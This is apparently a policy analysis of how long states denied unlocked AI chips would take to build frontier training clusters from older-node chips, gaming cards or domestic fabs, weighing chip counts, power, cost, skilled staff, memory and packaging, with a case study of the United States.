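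Using chips one generation old adds little to the cost of computing. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, a dollar spent on A100s in early 2023 bought about 79% as much computing as one spent on H100s. IFP, a Washington think tank, finds that companies kept past generations of chips in frontier training for roughly four years, which is close to Petrie and Aarne's estimate for unlocked chips. But those companies could replace old chips with better ones, which a state that has been refused new chips can't do.

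### How much is the node and how much is the design?

The M40's performance understates what a 28 nm chip can do, because the M40 came out before Nvidia added matrix units. These circuits multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which is most of the work in AI training. The A100 has both matrix units and ordinary arithmetic units. In 16-bit arithmetic, Nvidia rates its matrix units at 312 trillion operations per second and its ordinary units at 78 trillion.

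The A100 does about 28 times as much arithmetic per watt as the M40. *Exstill* (2026) cites measurements of how much energy smaller transistors save. Between 45 nm and 7 nm, the energy for an arithmetic operation fell by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3. The energy to read a small block of on-chip memory fell by a factor of 1.3 to 2.4, and the energy to send a signal along a wire fell by a factor of less than two. The M40 was already at 28 nm, so smaller transistors probably explain at most a factor of about four, and design changes, including the switch to 16-bit numbers, explain at least a factor of about seven.

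Google built its early tensor processing units (TPUs) specifically for AI, so they help show what a better design could do on old nodes. The third version, on 16 nm, ran at 123 trillion operations per second and drew up to 450 watts. The fixed benchmark would take about 1.2 million of them and 530 MW. Two companies with different designs reached nearly the same speed per chip at 12 to 16 nm.

No comparable training chip exists at 28 nm, so its performance has to be estimated. Moving from 28 to 16 nm roughly doubled transistor density and halved the power per operation. A 28 nm chip with the third TPU's design and area would therefore run at about 61 trillion operations per second for the same 450 watts. Reaching the benchmark would take 2.4 million of these chips and 1.1 GW, which is about a ninth as many chips and a fifth as much power as with M40s.

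Google's first TPU, which did use 28 nm, gives a more optimistic bound. It performed 92 trillion operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers at 75 watts, and a quarter as many on 16-bit ones. At that rate, the benchmark would take 6.3 million of these much smaller chips, but only 470 MW. However, the first TPU could only run models that were already trained. A training chip needs more complex arithmetic and faster memory, both of which use power.

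*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, goes much further and argues that a specialised 12 nm chip could match an H100. It models the gain from a newer node with this formula:

speedup = 1 / (r_bw/s_bw + r_c/s_c + r_l/s_l)

Each r is the share of the workload limited by memory bandwidth (bw), arithmetic (c) or delays in small dependent steps (l). Each s is how much faster that share runs on the newer node. Going from 12 nm to 3 nm speeds up arithmetic 14.5 times but leaves memory bandwidth unchanged. If arithmetic limits 64% of the work and bandwidth 26%, the whole job runs only 2.9 times faster.

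This result depends heavily on the 64% figure, which comes from BERT, a small language model from 2018. Frontier developers arrange their training to keep the arithmetic units busy. If the share were 90%, with almost all the rest limited by bandwidth, the same formula would give a speedup of about 6.4. But a 3 nm circuit uses 43% of the power of a 12 nm one, according to the article's own figures, so the newer node gives only about 2.3 times as much computing if electricity is the limit.

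The article then simulates a 12 nm chip, called Galileo, that reaches 590 trillion operations per second at 350 watts. In the simulation, which covers a single machine rather than a cluster, Galileo trains a set of standard models 1.1 times as fast as an H100 on average, though it is slower on BERT. The benchmark would take about 245,000 Galileos. But the V100, a real 12 nm chip of nearly the same area, reaches only 125 trillion operations per second. Groq, an American start-up, built a 14 nm chip rated at 188 trillion, but it has no external memory. A state could reasonably hope to beat the V100, but it would be unwise to plan on nearly five times its speed.

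Better designs also take time. *Defying Moore* puts the usual path from design code to a working chip at about 18 months. A state couldn't skip this by copying the V100's layout, because the layout suits only the manufacturing process it was designed for, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*.

### The cost argument and its limits

The best-known case against old chips is a 2020 cost model by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan 2020) reports that, over a three-year life, chips at 16 nm or below were at least ten times as cost-effective as older ones. Specialised AI designs gave a further factor of 10 to 1,000 over ordinary processors.

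The model compares chips with the same number of transistors, so a chip on an older node takes up more silicon. *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* reproduces some of the model's prices. A 5 nm wafer cost $16,988 and each chip cost $238, so a wafer held about 71 chips. A 16/12 nm wafer cost $3,984 and each chip cost $331, so a wafer held about 12. The older chip used about six times as much silicon but cost only 39% more, because its wafers were much cheaper.

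Later evidence also suggests that manufacturing cost isn't the main problem with older nodes. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes a chart by Google's Milind Shah in which the cost per transistor has been flat or rising since 28 nm. By contrast, *Defying Moore* reports that it halved between 12 and 3 nm, but a government could afford even that difference.

Most of the penalty in Khan and Mann's model comes from electricity. CSET's *AI Chips* concludes that the costs and delays of older chips make it "virtually impossible" to develop cutting-edge AI with them. More recent work still relies on this kind of estimate. In *Compute is not a commodity*, Buteau describes a 2026 paper by Wenqiang Lu that cites a 33-fold advantage for the newest nodes over trailing ones. Buteau warns that the number varies with electricity prices, utilisation and the chip chosen for comparison.

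A tenfold cost disadvantage would ruin a company with competitors, but a government with no other source of chips might accept it. Even the M40 cluster would use only about 25 terawatt-hours in 100 days, which costs $2 billion at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Finding 10 GW of generating capacity and connecting it to one site would be harder. A state refused chips would therefore run out of power connections, or of ways to make millions of chips work together, before it ran out of money for electricity, so the cost model identifies the wrong limit.

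### What the chip counts leave out

The table of chip counts treats a million slow chips as equal to 146,000 fast ones, but the slow chips would get somewhat less done because developers have to divide the work more finely. Developers train a model on batches of text and update it after each batch. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used batches of up to about 63 million tokens (words or pieces of words). That is about 430 tokens per chip in the H100 cluster, but only three per chip across 21 million M40s. Developers also split the model itself between chips, so no chip would literally receive three tokens, but the M40s would spend far more of their time exchanging results.

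Large clusters also break down more often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. The table below applies that failure rate per chip to each cluster and gives the number of wafers needed if 60% of the chips work.

| Cluster | Tokens per chip per batch | Time between failures | Wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 430 | 21 minutes | 3,900 |
| A100 | 136 | 7 minutes | 12,500 |
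| V100 | 54 | 2.6 minutes | 31,000 |
| 28 nm, TPU-like design | 27 | 78 seconds | 52,000 |
| M40 | 3 | 9 seconds | 383,000 |

Older chips run cooler and may fail less often, and good software can drop a faulty group of machines without stopping the rest. But a cluster that fails every nine seconds could hardly make progress, because saving and restoring a large model takes longer than that. With a failure every 2.6 minutes, training would be hard but probably possible for a team that has practised on smaller clusters.

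If a small fab started 5,000 wafers a month, it could supply the V100 cluster in about six months and the TPU-like 28 nm cluster in ten, but the M40 cluster would take more than six years. At the 2020 price for 16/12 nm, the V100 wafers would cost only about $120 million. The production times assume good yields and would triple if yields were 20%.

Memory could hold a state back more than logic. Each V100 has four stacks of HBM, so 1.16 million V100s need 4.6 million stacks, compared with 730,000 for the H100 cluster. The V100's HBM is older and simpler, but a state with an old logic fab and few sources of HBM would need six times as many stacks of its scarcest component.

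A slow enough chip might not need HBM. The M40 used conventional graphics memory, which delivered 288 gigabytes per second. With the same memory, the 28 nm TPU-like chip could move 4.7 bytes for every thousand operations. The A100, which has HBM, can move about 5, based on the bandwidth of 1,555 gigabytes per second listed by ALCF (2021), the supercomputing centre at Argonne National Laboratory. So a state that can't get HBM has some reason to prefer many slow chips to fewer fast ones.

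Memory bandwidth also makes the V100 slightly more competitive than its peak speed suggests. The A100's peak speed is 2.5 times the V100's, but *Defying Moore* measured only a 2.1-fold speedup on BERT, partly because memory bandwidth had improved less than arithmetic speed. If the 2.1-fold ratio held for frontier training, about 970,000 V100s would be enough.

### Gaming cards and ordinary processors

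Gaming cards are the best substitute a state could buy off the shelf. The matrix units in Nvidia's RTX 4090, a 2022 card, perform 165 trillion operations per second in the mode developers normally use for training. Reaching the benchmark would take about 880,000 cards and 400 MW. At the launch price of $1,599, the cards would cost $1.4 billion, probably less than the H100s.

The cards' main weakness is the slow connection between them. The 4090 has no direct link to other cards, so it has to use the computer's general-purpose PCIe connection. The A100's direct link is almost ten times as fast as the same generation of PCIe, according to Nvidia (2020). Each 4090 also has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so a large model has to be split over more cards. Utilisation would probably fall well below 40%, and at 20% the state would need 1.75 million cards. Still, an arrangement that locked data-centre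 chips but not the best gaming cards would leave a large gap. But a state can't make such cards with an old fab, because the 4090 comes from the same generation of factories as the H100.

Ordinary server processors are a poor choice. A 64-core AMD processor from 2021 performs about 5 trillion operations per second at 280 watts, so reaching the benchmark would take 29 million of them and 8 GW of power. Some newer Intel processors contain matrix units and come close to a V100's theoretical peak speed, but they have less memory bandwidth and also need an advanced fab.

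### The oldest practical node

On the fixed benchmark, replacement is clearly practical at 7 nm, which SMIC in China already produces. It remains practical at 12 to 16 nm, where real chips have reached the necessary speed and the cluster would draw 0.7 to 1.1 GW. The state would have to run about a million accelerators as one machine, several times more than in the H100 cluster, so even this would be a national project.

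At 28 nm, the node planned for India's first large commercial fab, replacement is no longer practical for a 100-day run, because the site would need about 2 GW and 2.4 million chips of a kind that nobody has built. Spreading the run over a year would cut this to about 640,000 chips and 600 MW. That makes 28 nm a possible exception if a new design works well and the government accepts the delay. Nodes older than 28 nm, including the roughly 90 nm of Russia's own fabs, are not feasible for a cluster of this size. Better algorithms could loosen these limits over time.

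The moving benchmark is much harder to meet with older chips. To match the 676,000 H100s that would fit in a site the size of Colossus 2, a state would need 2.1 million A100s and about 1.7 GW, or 5.4 million V100s and 3.2 GW. Even 7 nm chips are marginal by this standard, and they become less practical each time the largest cluster grows.

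## How far do money, engineers and electricity limit a state?

A government that wants unlocked chips, new or old, has to pay for them and power them. If nobody will sell them, it also needs people who can make them.

### The price of a cluster

Meta's data centre in Aiken, South Carolina, is almost exactly the size of the fixed benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, it reached 147,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026 with about 58,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, at a capital cost of $4.9 billion. Anthropic's Lake Mariner site uses Google's chips, which are a little cheaper. At that site's price per unit of compute, the fixed benchmark would cost about $4 billion.

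Those prices apply only if a seller is willing. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs on Huawei's own chips and had 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026, at a cost of $6.4 billion. Epoch AI projects that it will grow to 141,000, for a total of $13.3 billion. It would then cost 2.7 times as much as Aiken and need 2.7 times as much power. The Huawei figures are uncertain, though. On the day Epoch AI published this projection, it also cut its projection for Huawei's Wuhu site from 222,000 to 151,000 H100-equivalents but left the cost almost unchanged.

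The moving benchmark has changed since September. By late November 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, about ten times the fixed benchmark. Aiken cost about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, and at that rate a copy of Colossus 2 would cost $47 billion. At the typical figure of $44 billion per gigawatt in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), it would cost $55 billion. Around $50 billion is a fair estimate. Nvidia's next generation won't lower the price of a gigawatt, although each gigawatt will do more computing. Foxconn's chairman expects a gigawatt to cost up to $47 billion, as reported in Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

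A state that wanted to keep up would have to pay this repeatedly. Epoch AI finds that the largest site's compute has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a copy of Colossus 2 that took three years to build would have about a thirty-fifth of the leading site's compute when finished. Meta's Hyperion is due to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. At Aiken's price per unit, that much compute would cost more than $120 billion.

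American companies already spend on this scale. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). They planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware reported after the first quarter. Not all of that money goes to AI, but the 2026 total would pay for a fixed benchmark cluster every two and a half days.

### The price of a fab and of a whole industry

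A state that can't buy chips needs at least one fab. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), by the consulting firm BCG and the US chip industry's trade association, SIA, puts the cost of building an advanced logic or memory fab and running it for ten years at $30 to $40 billion. Prices have probably risen since. In March 2025 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion for six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, or about $27 billion per fab before most of the running costs.

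BCG and SIA also made the standard estimate of what full self-sufficiency would cost, with every major region making all the chips it used in 2019 and having its own design firms, software, tools and materials. This would take $900 to $1,225 billion up front, including $350 to $420 billion for the United States and $175 to $250 billion for China. It would also add $45 to $125 billion a year in running costs. BCG's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) repeats the up-front total without updating it, and there seems to be no newer estimate.

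The BCG and SIA estimate is a poor guide to what a state denied AI chips would pay. Such a state could skip the fabs that make chips for cars, phones and household electronics, which account for most of the total. But the total leaves out failed projects and any growth in demand since 2019. BCG and SIA were also arguing against self-sufficiency and for $20 to $50 billion in American subsidies, so a very large total helped their case.

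A smaller, more relevant estimate in the same report is that the United States would need two or three new fabs to make the advanced logic chips for its critical infrastructure by 2030, costing about $63 billion to build and run for ten years. In one month, one such fab would start at least 20,000 wafers, about five times as many as the whole benchmark cluster needs. However, this estimate assumes that the fabs can buy foreign tools. Replacing the world's design firms, design software and tools in every region accounts for $130 to $400 billion of the larger estimate, and BCG and SIA allow 5 to 15 years of research before the first product is ready.

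### What each state can afford

The table below compares a site like Colossus 2 with each state's yearly economic output and electricity generation. It assumes that the site costs $50 billion and draws 1.6 GW, which includes about 30% for cooling and other overheads. Output figures are for 2025 and generation figures are for 2024, and both are rounded. Generation is averaged over the year, so it is well below each country's installed capacity.

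| | Output ($ trillion) | State money for chips, or other large funds | Site's cost as share of output | Average generation (GW) | Generation since 2019 | Site's share of generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31 | $39bn in factory grants | 0.2% | 500 | Growing slowly | 0.3% |
| China | 19 | About $100bn in the state chip fund | 0.3% | 1,150 | Growing fast | 0.1% |
| Taiwan | 0.9 | No large fund, but TSMC invested about $41bn in 2025 | 6% | 33 | Growing slowly | 5% |
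| South Korea | 1.9 | About $100bn fund for strategic industries | 3% | 70 | Growing slowly | 2% |
| Japan | 4.3 | About $65bn for chips and AI by 2030 | 1% | 115 | Flat | 1% |
| Netherlands and Germany | 6.3 | Part of about $50bn planned under the EU Chips Act | 0.8% | 70 | Falling | 2% |
| India | 4.1 | About $10bn approved in 2021 | 1% | 230 | Growing fast | 0.7% |
| Saudi Arabia and UAE | 1.8 | Over $2tn in sovereign funds | 3% | 70 | Growing fast | 2% |
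| Russia | 2.5 | About $50bn in liquid reserves | 2% | 140 | Growing slowly | 1% |

Every state in the table could afford the fixed benchmark. At $4.9 billion, it would cost Taiwan, the smallest of these economies, about half a percent of one year's output, and the others a smaller share. A government that cared enough could afford even Huawei's price.

The moving benchmark is harder to afford. All nine states could probably spend $50 billion once, but South Korea would use up half of its industrial fund, and Russia would empty its liquid reserves. If the price rises above $100 billion by 2028, only the United States, China and the Gulf states could pay it without a national emergency. Japan and Germany are rich enough, but their voters would have to accept additional spending about as large as the defence budget.

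China's experience suggests that money stops mattering well before a state has everything it needs. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) puts China's main chip fund at close to $100 billion. Egan also quotes Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the AI company DeepSeek, as saying that money had never been the problem for his company, but bans on advanced chips were. CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* found in 2021 that the subsidies available to Chinese toolmakers probably exceeded what the young industry could use efficiently.

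### Electricity and the wait for a connection

The fixed benchmark needs about 200 MW with H100s and about 170 MW with the newer chips at Aiken. Even 200 MW is only 0.6% of Taiwan's average generation. A 1.6 GW site is also manageable for most of the others, at 2% or less of average generation, but it would take 5% of Taiwan's. The Emirates alone would need about 8%, and the Netherlands alone more than 10%.

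Growth in electricity generation matters as well, because a new site then doesn't have to take power from existing users. China's average generation rose by almost 300 GW between 2019 and 2024, enough to power a new site the size of Colossus 2 every ten days. India's rose by nearly 50 GW and America's by about 25 GW, while Germany's fell by more than 10 GW.

As with older chips, the price of electricity is a minor problem. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre with 1 GW of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year, with the cost of the hardware spread over its working life. Its assumptions about prices and use imply an annual power bill of about $590 million, or 7% of the total.

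Getting connected takes longer. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large operator typically waits 22 months between project approval and the first running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These estimates leave out early land permits and the effects of the recent war between the United States and Iran, which could add six months or more in the Emirates. Individual projects vary a lot. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had its first 147 MW after 13 months, while the American company Colt took six years after buying land in Mumbai to open a 100 MW site.

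These waiting times apply to companies. A government in a hurry could move its own site to the front of the queue or close an aluminium smelter, since a large one draws more power than the fixed benchmark cluster and already has a grid connection. If it hosts locked clusters, it could replace their chips. A gigawatt is harder to free up in these ways, and new power plants are slow to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of gas turbines, has sold out through 2028, and that large transformers take more than two years to arrive in North America.

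The wait for electricity therefore matters more to a state that can buy chips. Willing sellers could deliver them within months, and a Korean or German cluster might then wait years for a grid connection. A state that has to build a fab first can prepare the cluster's site in the meantime. BCG and SIA say fabs typically take two to four years to build and bring into production, so even the German wait would add little delay.

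### What engineers know but can't write down

An experienced fab engineer can look at the pattern of dead chips on a wafer and tell which of several hundred steps went wrong. This skill is much harder to write down than the recipe for etching a layer, which includes the gas, the temperature and the number of seconds. People learn such tacit knowledge by working next to someone who already has it, and they take it with them when they change jobs. A state can steal blueprints or take a machine apart and still lack this knowledge.

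The usual evidence that technical talent is the main obstacle is a 2021 CSET survey of seven industry experts, described in AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. The experts rated "talent with technical know-how" as China's most important bottleneck in making chip tools. They gave it about as much weight as investment, blueprints and access to foreign machines for inspection combined. The panel was very small and was judging Chinese toolmaking, so the ranking may not hold for fabs or for other countries.

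But ASML's history supports the experts. BCG and SIA report that ASML invested $8 billion to bring EUV lithography into production, on top of earlier research that it shared with partners. That is less than the price of two benchmark clusters, and every government in the table could pay it. But 23 years passed between the founding of the American EUV consortium in 1997 and TSMC's first 5 nm chips in 2020. Even Nikon and Canon, with decades of experience in lithography, never brought EUV into production.

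### Can a state hire the people it lacks?

SMIC is the best example of a company that advanced by hiring the right people. Liang Mong Song was a senior researcher at TSMC and then worked for Samsung before he joined SMIC as co-chief executive in 2017. SMIC was making 28 nm chips at the time and began producing 14 nm chips in 2019. In 2022, outside analysts found a 7 nm chip that it had made. AI Futures Project credits Liang and the engineers he brought with him for making SMIC globally competitive. With these hires, SMIC advanced one generation of technology in about two years and two generations in less than five.

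However, when Liang arrived, SMIC had been running fabs for well over a decade and owned immersion DUV machines from ASML. The Hoover Institution's *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism* (2023) describes how China had courted foreign capital and hired expatriate engineers to build up its chip companies. Few states have a workforce like this for a new leader to improve. Even SMIC has apparently not reached a viable yield at 5 nm.

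Even TSMC, the company with the most experience, took about four and a half years from announcing its Arizona fab, built from bare ground, to starting production. It had the money, the tools and a process that already worked in Taiwan. It announced the fab in May 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed this to 2025 because it could not find enough workers with the skills to install the equipment, and it flew in technicians from Taiwan. Production began in late 2024 after all, and by then roughly half of the 2,200 staff had come from Taiwan.

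A refused state would probably need longer than TSMC did, since it would have to recruit people from several companies who hadn't worked together and get them to agree on a process. BCG and SIA say a fab needs 3,000 to 6,000 staff, most of them skilled technicians. A few famous engineers can train this workforce but not replace it.

Hiring has helped least with toolmaking. China's state-backed EUV project has recruited former ASML employees, and people in the project said its prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without them, according to a Reuters report that AI Futures Project cites. But so far the prototype has produced EUV light and no working chips. AI Futures Project also points out that a toolmaker needs a fab that will run real wafers on its unfinished machines. Chinese fabs have mostly refused to do this because ASML's machines give higher yields. A full cut-off would change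 that, because the fabs would have no better alternative.

China has done better with tools that are easier to make. CSET reports that Chinese toolmakers gained market share over the five years to 2024, and it expects them to reinvest the revenue in more advanced tools. But AMEC, one of the strongest of them, was founded in 2004, so this progress took about two decades.

Governments can also make hiring harder. In October 2022 the United States began requiring Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China, and American toolmakers withdrew staff within days. Keyholders could agree on a similar rule. Enforcement is inconsistent once people have moved, and ASML has struggled even to keep track of its former employees, partly because of privacy laws.

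It is unclear how many engineers would come. CSET counted about 1,100 Chinese nationals at foreign toolmakers in 2021 and found that few went home, though those who did often got top jobs. Geopolitechs quotes Yin Zhiyao, who runs AMEC and spent years in the American industry, as saying that many are now returning quickly. He has an interest in saying so, but American restrictions may well have persuaded some to return since 2021. Even China doesn't have enough skilled staff, and executives at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2026 complained that the AI boom was straining equipment and workforce, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip industry leaders say AI demand is straining equipment and talent*.

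This evidence suggests that a state can buy the skills to run a fab, but only if it can also get the tools. Acquiring the skills takes perhaps two to five years if the state already has fabs and at least five if it doesn't. No state has yet bought the ability to make the hardest tools, and BCG and SIA's range of 5 to 15 years looks optimistic for EUV.

The states therefore differ much more in skilled people than in money or electricity. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States already have the staff to run advanced fabs, although BCG and SIA note that about 40% of America's high-skilled chip workers were born abroad. Japan has excellent toolmakers but little recent experience with advanced logic, and the Netherlands and Germany are in a similar position. China has people with each of these skills, but too few of them. India has about a fifth of the world's chip designers but hardly anyone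 who has run a fab. Russia has been losing engineers since 2022. Abu Dhabi could pay for a fab out of one year's investment returns, but it would have to recruit almost all the staff from abroad.

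## How long would the United States be held back?

American companies design most of the world's accelerators, and fabs in Arizona can make the processors for them. But at the end of 2026 no plant in the United States makes HBM in volume, and TSMC still relies on Taiwan to package AI processors. So how long a refusal would hold the country back depends mostly on whether a few Asian suppliers keep selling to it.

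### Processors from Arizona

TSMC's first Arizona fab runs a 4 nm process in the same family as the one used for the H100, so it could probably make H100 processors with little or no redesign. Silicon Wire's *TSMC Arizona Turns Profitable* dates volume production of Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors there to October 2025. Silicon Wire is an obscure site, but Nvidia and TSMC did present a first Blackwell wafer in Phoenix that month.

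The fab's output is uncertain. TSMC says only that the whole campus will produce "tens of thousands" of wafers a month. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona* gives 10,000 a month at the start and 20,000 at full capacity. 3D InCites' *IFTLE 622 TSMC chip and package activity in the U.S* (2025) cites a Taiwanese newspaper's forecast of 30,000 by mid-2025. Tweakers' *TSMC's 3nm-chipfabriek in Arizona begint productie in 2026* reports an early TSMC plan for more than 600,000 a year from the first two fabs, or about 25,000 a month each. The calculations below use 20,000, the lowest of the full-capacity figures. Early Arizona yields were already above Taiwan's, according to Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024), so there is little reason to assume poor yields.

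TSMC is building more fabs in Arizona. It has finished the second building and plans high-volume production there from the third quarter of 2027 (Observer, *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges*, 2026). Equipment for a third fab should arrive in September 2027, and workers are preparing the site for a fourth (Monica Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). In July 2026 the company added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, for a total of $265 billion. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said this would probably pay for at least four more plants, but he gave no firm schedule (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

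Intel also has an advanced fab in Arizona, Fab 52, which runs a process called 18A. Intel put its first 18A chip into mass production there in late 2025, according to a press report reposted on SemiWiki as *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. TrendForce (2025) cites an estimate that Fab 52 can handle about twice as many wafers a month as TSMC's first Arizona fab, which would put Fab 52 at around 40,000.

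A refused government couldn't send Nvidia's designs to Intel unchanged, though, because 18A supplies power from the back of the wafer and engineers would have to redo the layout. Wei says a customer needs about five years to learn a new process, run test chips on it and build up production. He was answering a question about competition from Intel and Samsung, so he had an incentive to give a long figure. The usual 18 months from design code to working chip is a more plausible minimum for a government in a hurry, but even that is much slower than staying with TSMC's process.

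Elon Musk's planned Terafab is further off. Observer reports that Musk aims to produce a test chip in mid-2027 and start volume production in the second half of 2028, though he admits the dates are very uncertain.

### Memory and packaging

Micron is the only American company that makes memory chips in the United States. In May 2026 its fab in Manassas, Virginia, began making what Micron (2026) calls the most advanced memory ever produced in the country, on its 1-alpha process. But the fab makes conventional memory for cars, weapons and network equipment. Evertiq's *Micron starts 1α DRAM production at Virginia fab in $2 billion expansion* (2026) reports that qualified output is expected by the end of 2026.

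Micron's first new fab in Boise, Idaho, will use more advanced processes and should produce its first wafers in mid-2027. It is the country's first new memory fab in over two decades, according to the Spokesman-Review's *U.S.’s biggest memory-chip maker, Boise’s Micron, booms as never before*. Work on a larger site in Clay, New York, began in January 2026. Micron aims to eventually make 40% of its DRAM, the type of memory chip inside HBM, in the United States. It now plans to spend more than $250 billion in the country through 2035, according to Joseph Chen (2026), in *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout*.

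After a plant produces its first wafers, engineers still have to raise the yield, and then another plant has to stack the memory chips to make HBM. Micron does its stacking in Asia and has said only that it will bring this work to the United States later. SK Hynix plans to open a stacking plant in Indiana in 2028, but its memory chips would still come from South Korea.

Packaging has a similar gap. In January 2026 TSMC was still applying for a permit to build an advanced packaging plant in Arizona, according to Focus Taiwan. Amkor, an American packaging company that works with TSMC, is building one nearby and aims to start production in early 2028. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* notes that TSMC's planned plants would let American customers buy chips both made and packaged in the United States. Even with its Taiwanese plants running, TSMC can't meet demand, and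 Wei said in July that tight packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth.

Intel offers an alternative to TSMC's packaging. Its plant in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, already does advanced packaging, and Intel has sold processors joined to HBM using EMIB, its method of placing small silicon bridges in the base. Wei said he would welcome a newer version, EMIB-T, because it would relieve some of the demand on TSMC. A processor designed for TSMC's packaging would need new connections before Intel could package it, so switching would probably take about a year.

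### Making an unlocked version of a locked chip

The easiest option for a government that was refused permission would be to resume making the last accelerator sold without locks. If the fab still had the masks, engineers would not need to redesign anything, so keyholders would have good reason to demand that chipmakers destroy those masks.

If only locked designs remained, the delay would depend on where the lock sits. Some locks rely on firmware or fuses. The chip checks each licence against the keyholders' public keys, which the manufacturer may load by blowing fuses when it tests the finished chip. In that case, the manufacturer could load the American government's key instead, or leave the lock off, without changing the masks. Even processors already halfway through the fab could come out unlocked. This wouldn't unlock chips already in data centres, because the manufacturer has already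 set their fuses.

Disabling a lock built into a chip's circuits requires new masks. An outsider would have to find and defeat the thousands of security blocks in Petrie's off-switch design one by one. The chip's designer knows where they all are and might be able to wire every block permanently to "on" by changing a few of the upper layers, which hold the wiring. The fab could then reuse the masks for the transistors underneath. Removing the blocks altogether would require a new layout and a full set of new masks.

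Ordinary production takes about four to five months from order to packaged chip, with roughly three months in the fab and the rest in packaging and testing. Changing a few wiring masks might add two months. Changing the full set might add perhaps six, since engineers would also have to check the whole design again. Nvidia's experience suggests that a small change can be quick. In August 2024 the company said it had changed a mask for Blackwell to improve the yield, and it was shipping the chips in volume by that winter.

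New masks could be harder to get than these times suggest. TSMC makes its most advanced masks in Taiwan, and Japanese companies supply nearly all the blank plates for EUV masks. Intel makes masks in California and Oregon, but for its own processes.

### The wafer arithmetic

The same formula gives the number of wafers for processors and for memory:

W = N × d / (g × y)

N is the number of accelerators, d is the number of chips of that kind in each one, g is the number that fit on a wafer, and y is the share that work. For the H100's processor, d is 1 and g is about 63. For its memory, d is 40, because each accelerator has five stacks of eight chips, and g is about 580, because an HBM memory chip is roughly 110 square millimetres. The table uses an assumed yield of 60% for both and also includes Nvidia's newer B300, which has two processor chips and eight stacks of twelve memory chips.

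| For the fixed benchmark | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 146,000 | 58,000 |
| Working processor chips per wafer | 38 | 38 |
| Processor wafers | 3,900 | 3,100 |
| Share of the first Arizona fab's output | 6 days | 5 days |
| HBM stacks | 730,000 | 464,000 |
| Memory chips | 5.8 million | 5.6 million |
| Memory wafers | 17,000 | 16,000 |

The fab could start enough processor wafers for the whole benchmark in under a week, or in 17 days if the yield were only 20%. More fabs would barely shorten the wait, because each wafer would still take about three months to produce.

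The cluster needs more than four times as many memory wafers as processor wafers. A memory fab starting 20,000 wafers a month could supply the memory wafers in less than a month, but the United States has no such fab set up for HBM. The moving benchmark, now about 1.475 million H100-equivalents, would need roughly 39,000 processor wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. The first Arizona fab would take two months to make the processor wafers, and a memory fab of that size would take more than eight months to make the memory wafers.

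### If foreign companies keep selling

With willing sellers, the United States would need about 3 to 11 months to reach the fixed benchmark. Nvidia added roughly 7 million H100-equivalents in the latest year, so the benchmark is about eight days of its output. If the lock is in fuses, Nvidia could divert chips already near the end of production. If removing the lock requires a full set of new masks, the design work and one production cycle would take most of a year.

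TSMC's packaging lines are full, but much of that capacity is making chips for Nvidia, Google and other American companies. The US government would only need these companies to give up their places in the queue.

Installing the chips would add little time if they replaced locked chips at existing sites. Even a new site can fill up quickly once it has power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, took its first Nvidia GB200 chips in June 2025 and was running an estimated 100,000 by December. Together, those chips provide more computing power than the fixed benchmark.

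Matching Colossus 2 would use about 11 weeks of Nvidia's production. The United States could probably do it in 6 to 15 months, and would then be close to the moving benchmark again.

### If they stop selling

If foreign companies refused new sales at the end of 2026, the first processors could leave the Arizona fab after about three months, as long as the fab kept running and had usable masks. But they would still need memory. Micron couldn't be sure of getting HBM from its plants in Taiwan and Japan, because those governments could block exports. The new Boise fab would help only if most of its foreign equipment had already arrived, and even then it probably wouldn't produce much usable memory before 2028.

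Micron could also convert its Manassas fab. The 1-alpha process there doesn't need EUV machines, and Samsung has made a recent generation of HBM on a process of the same class. But Micron would have to design a suitable memory chip, add the equipment for drilling vertical connections, and build a stacking line in the United States. A reasonable guess is that it would need two to three years to produce enough stacks for the fixed benchmark. Adapting packaging at Intel's plant would take about a year, so memory would determine the length of the delay.

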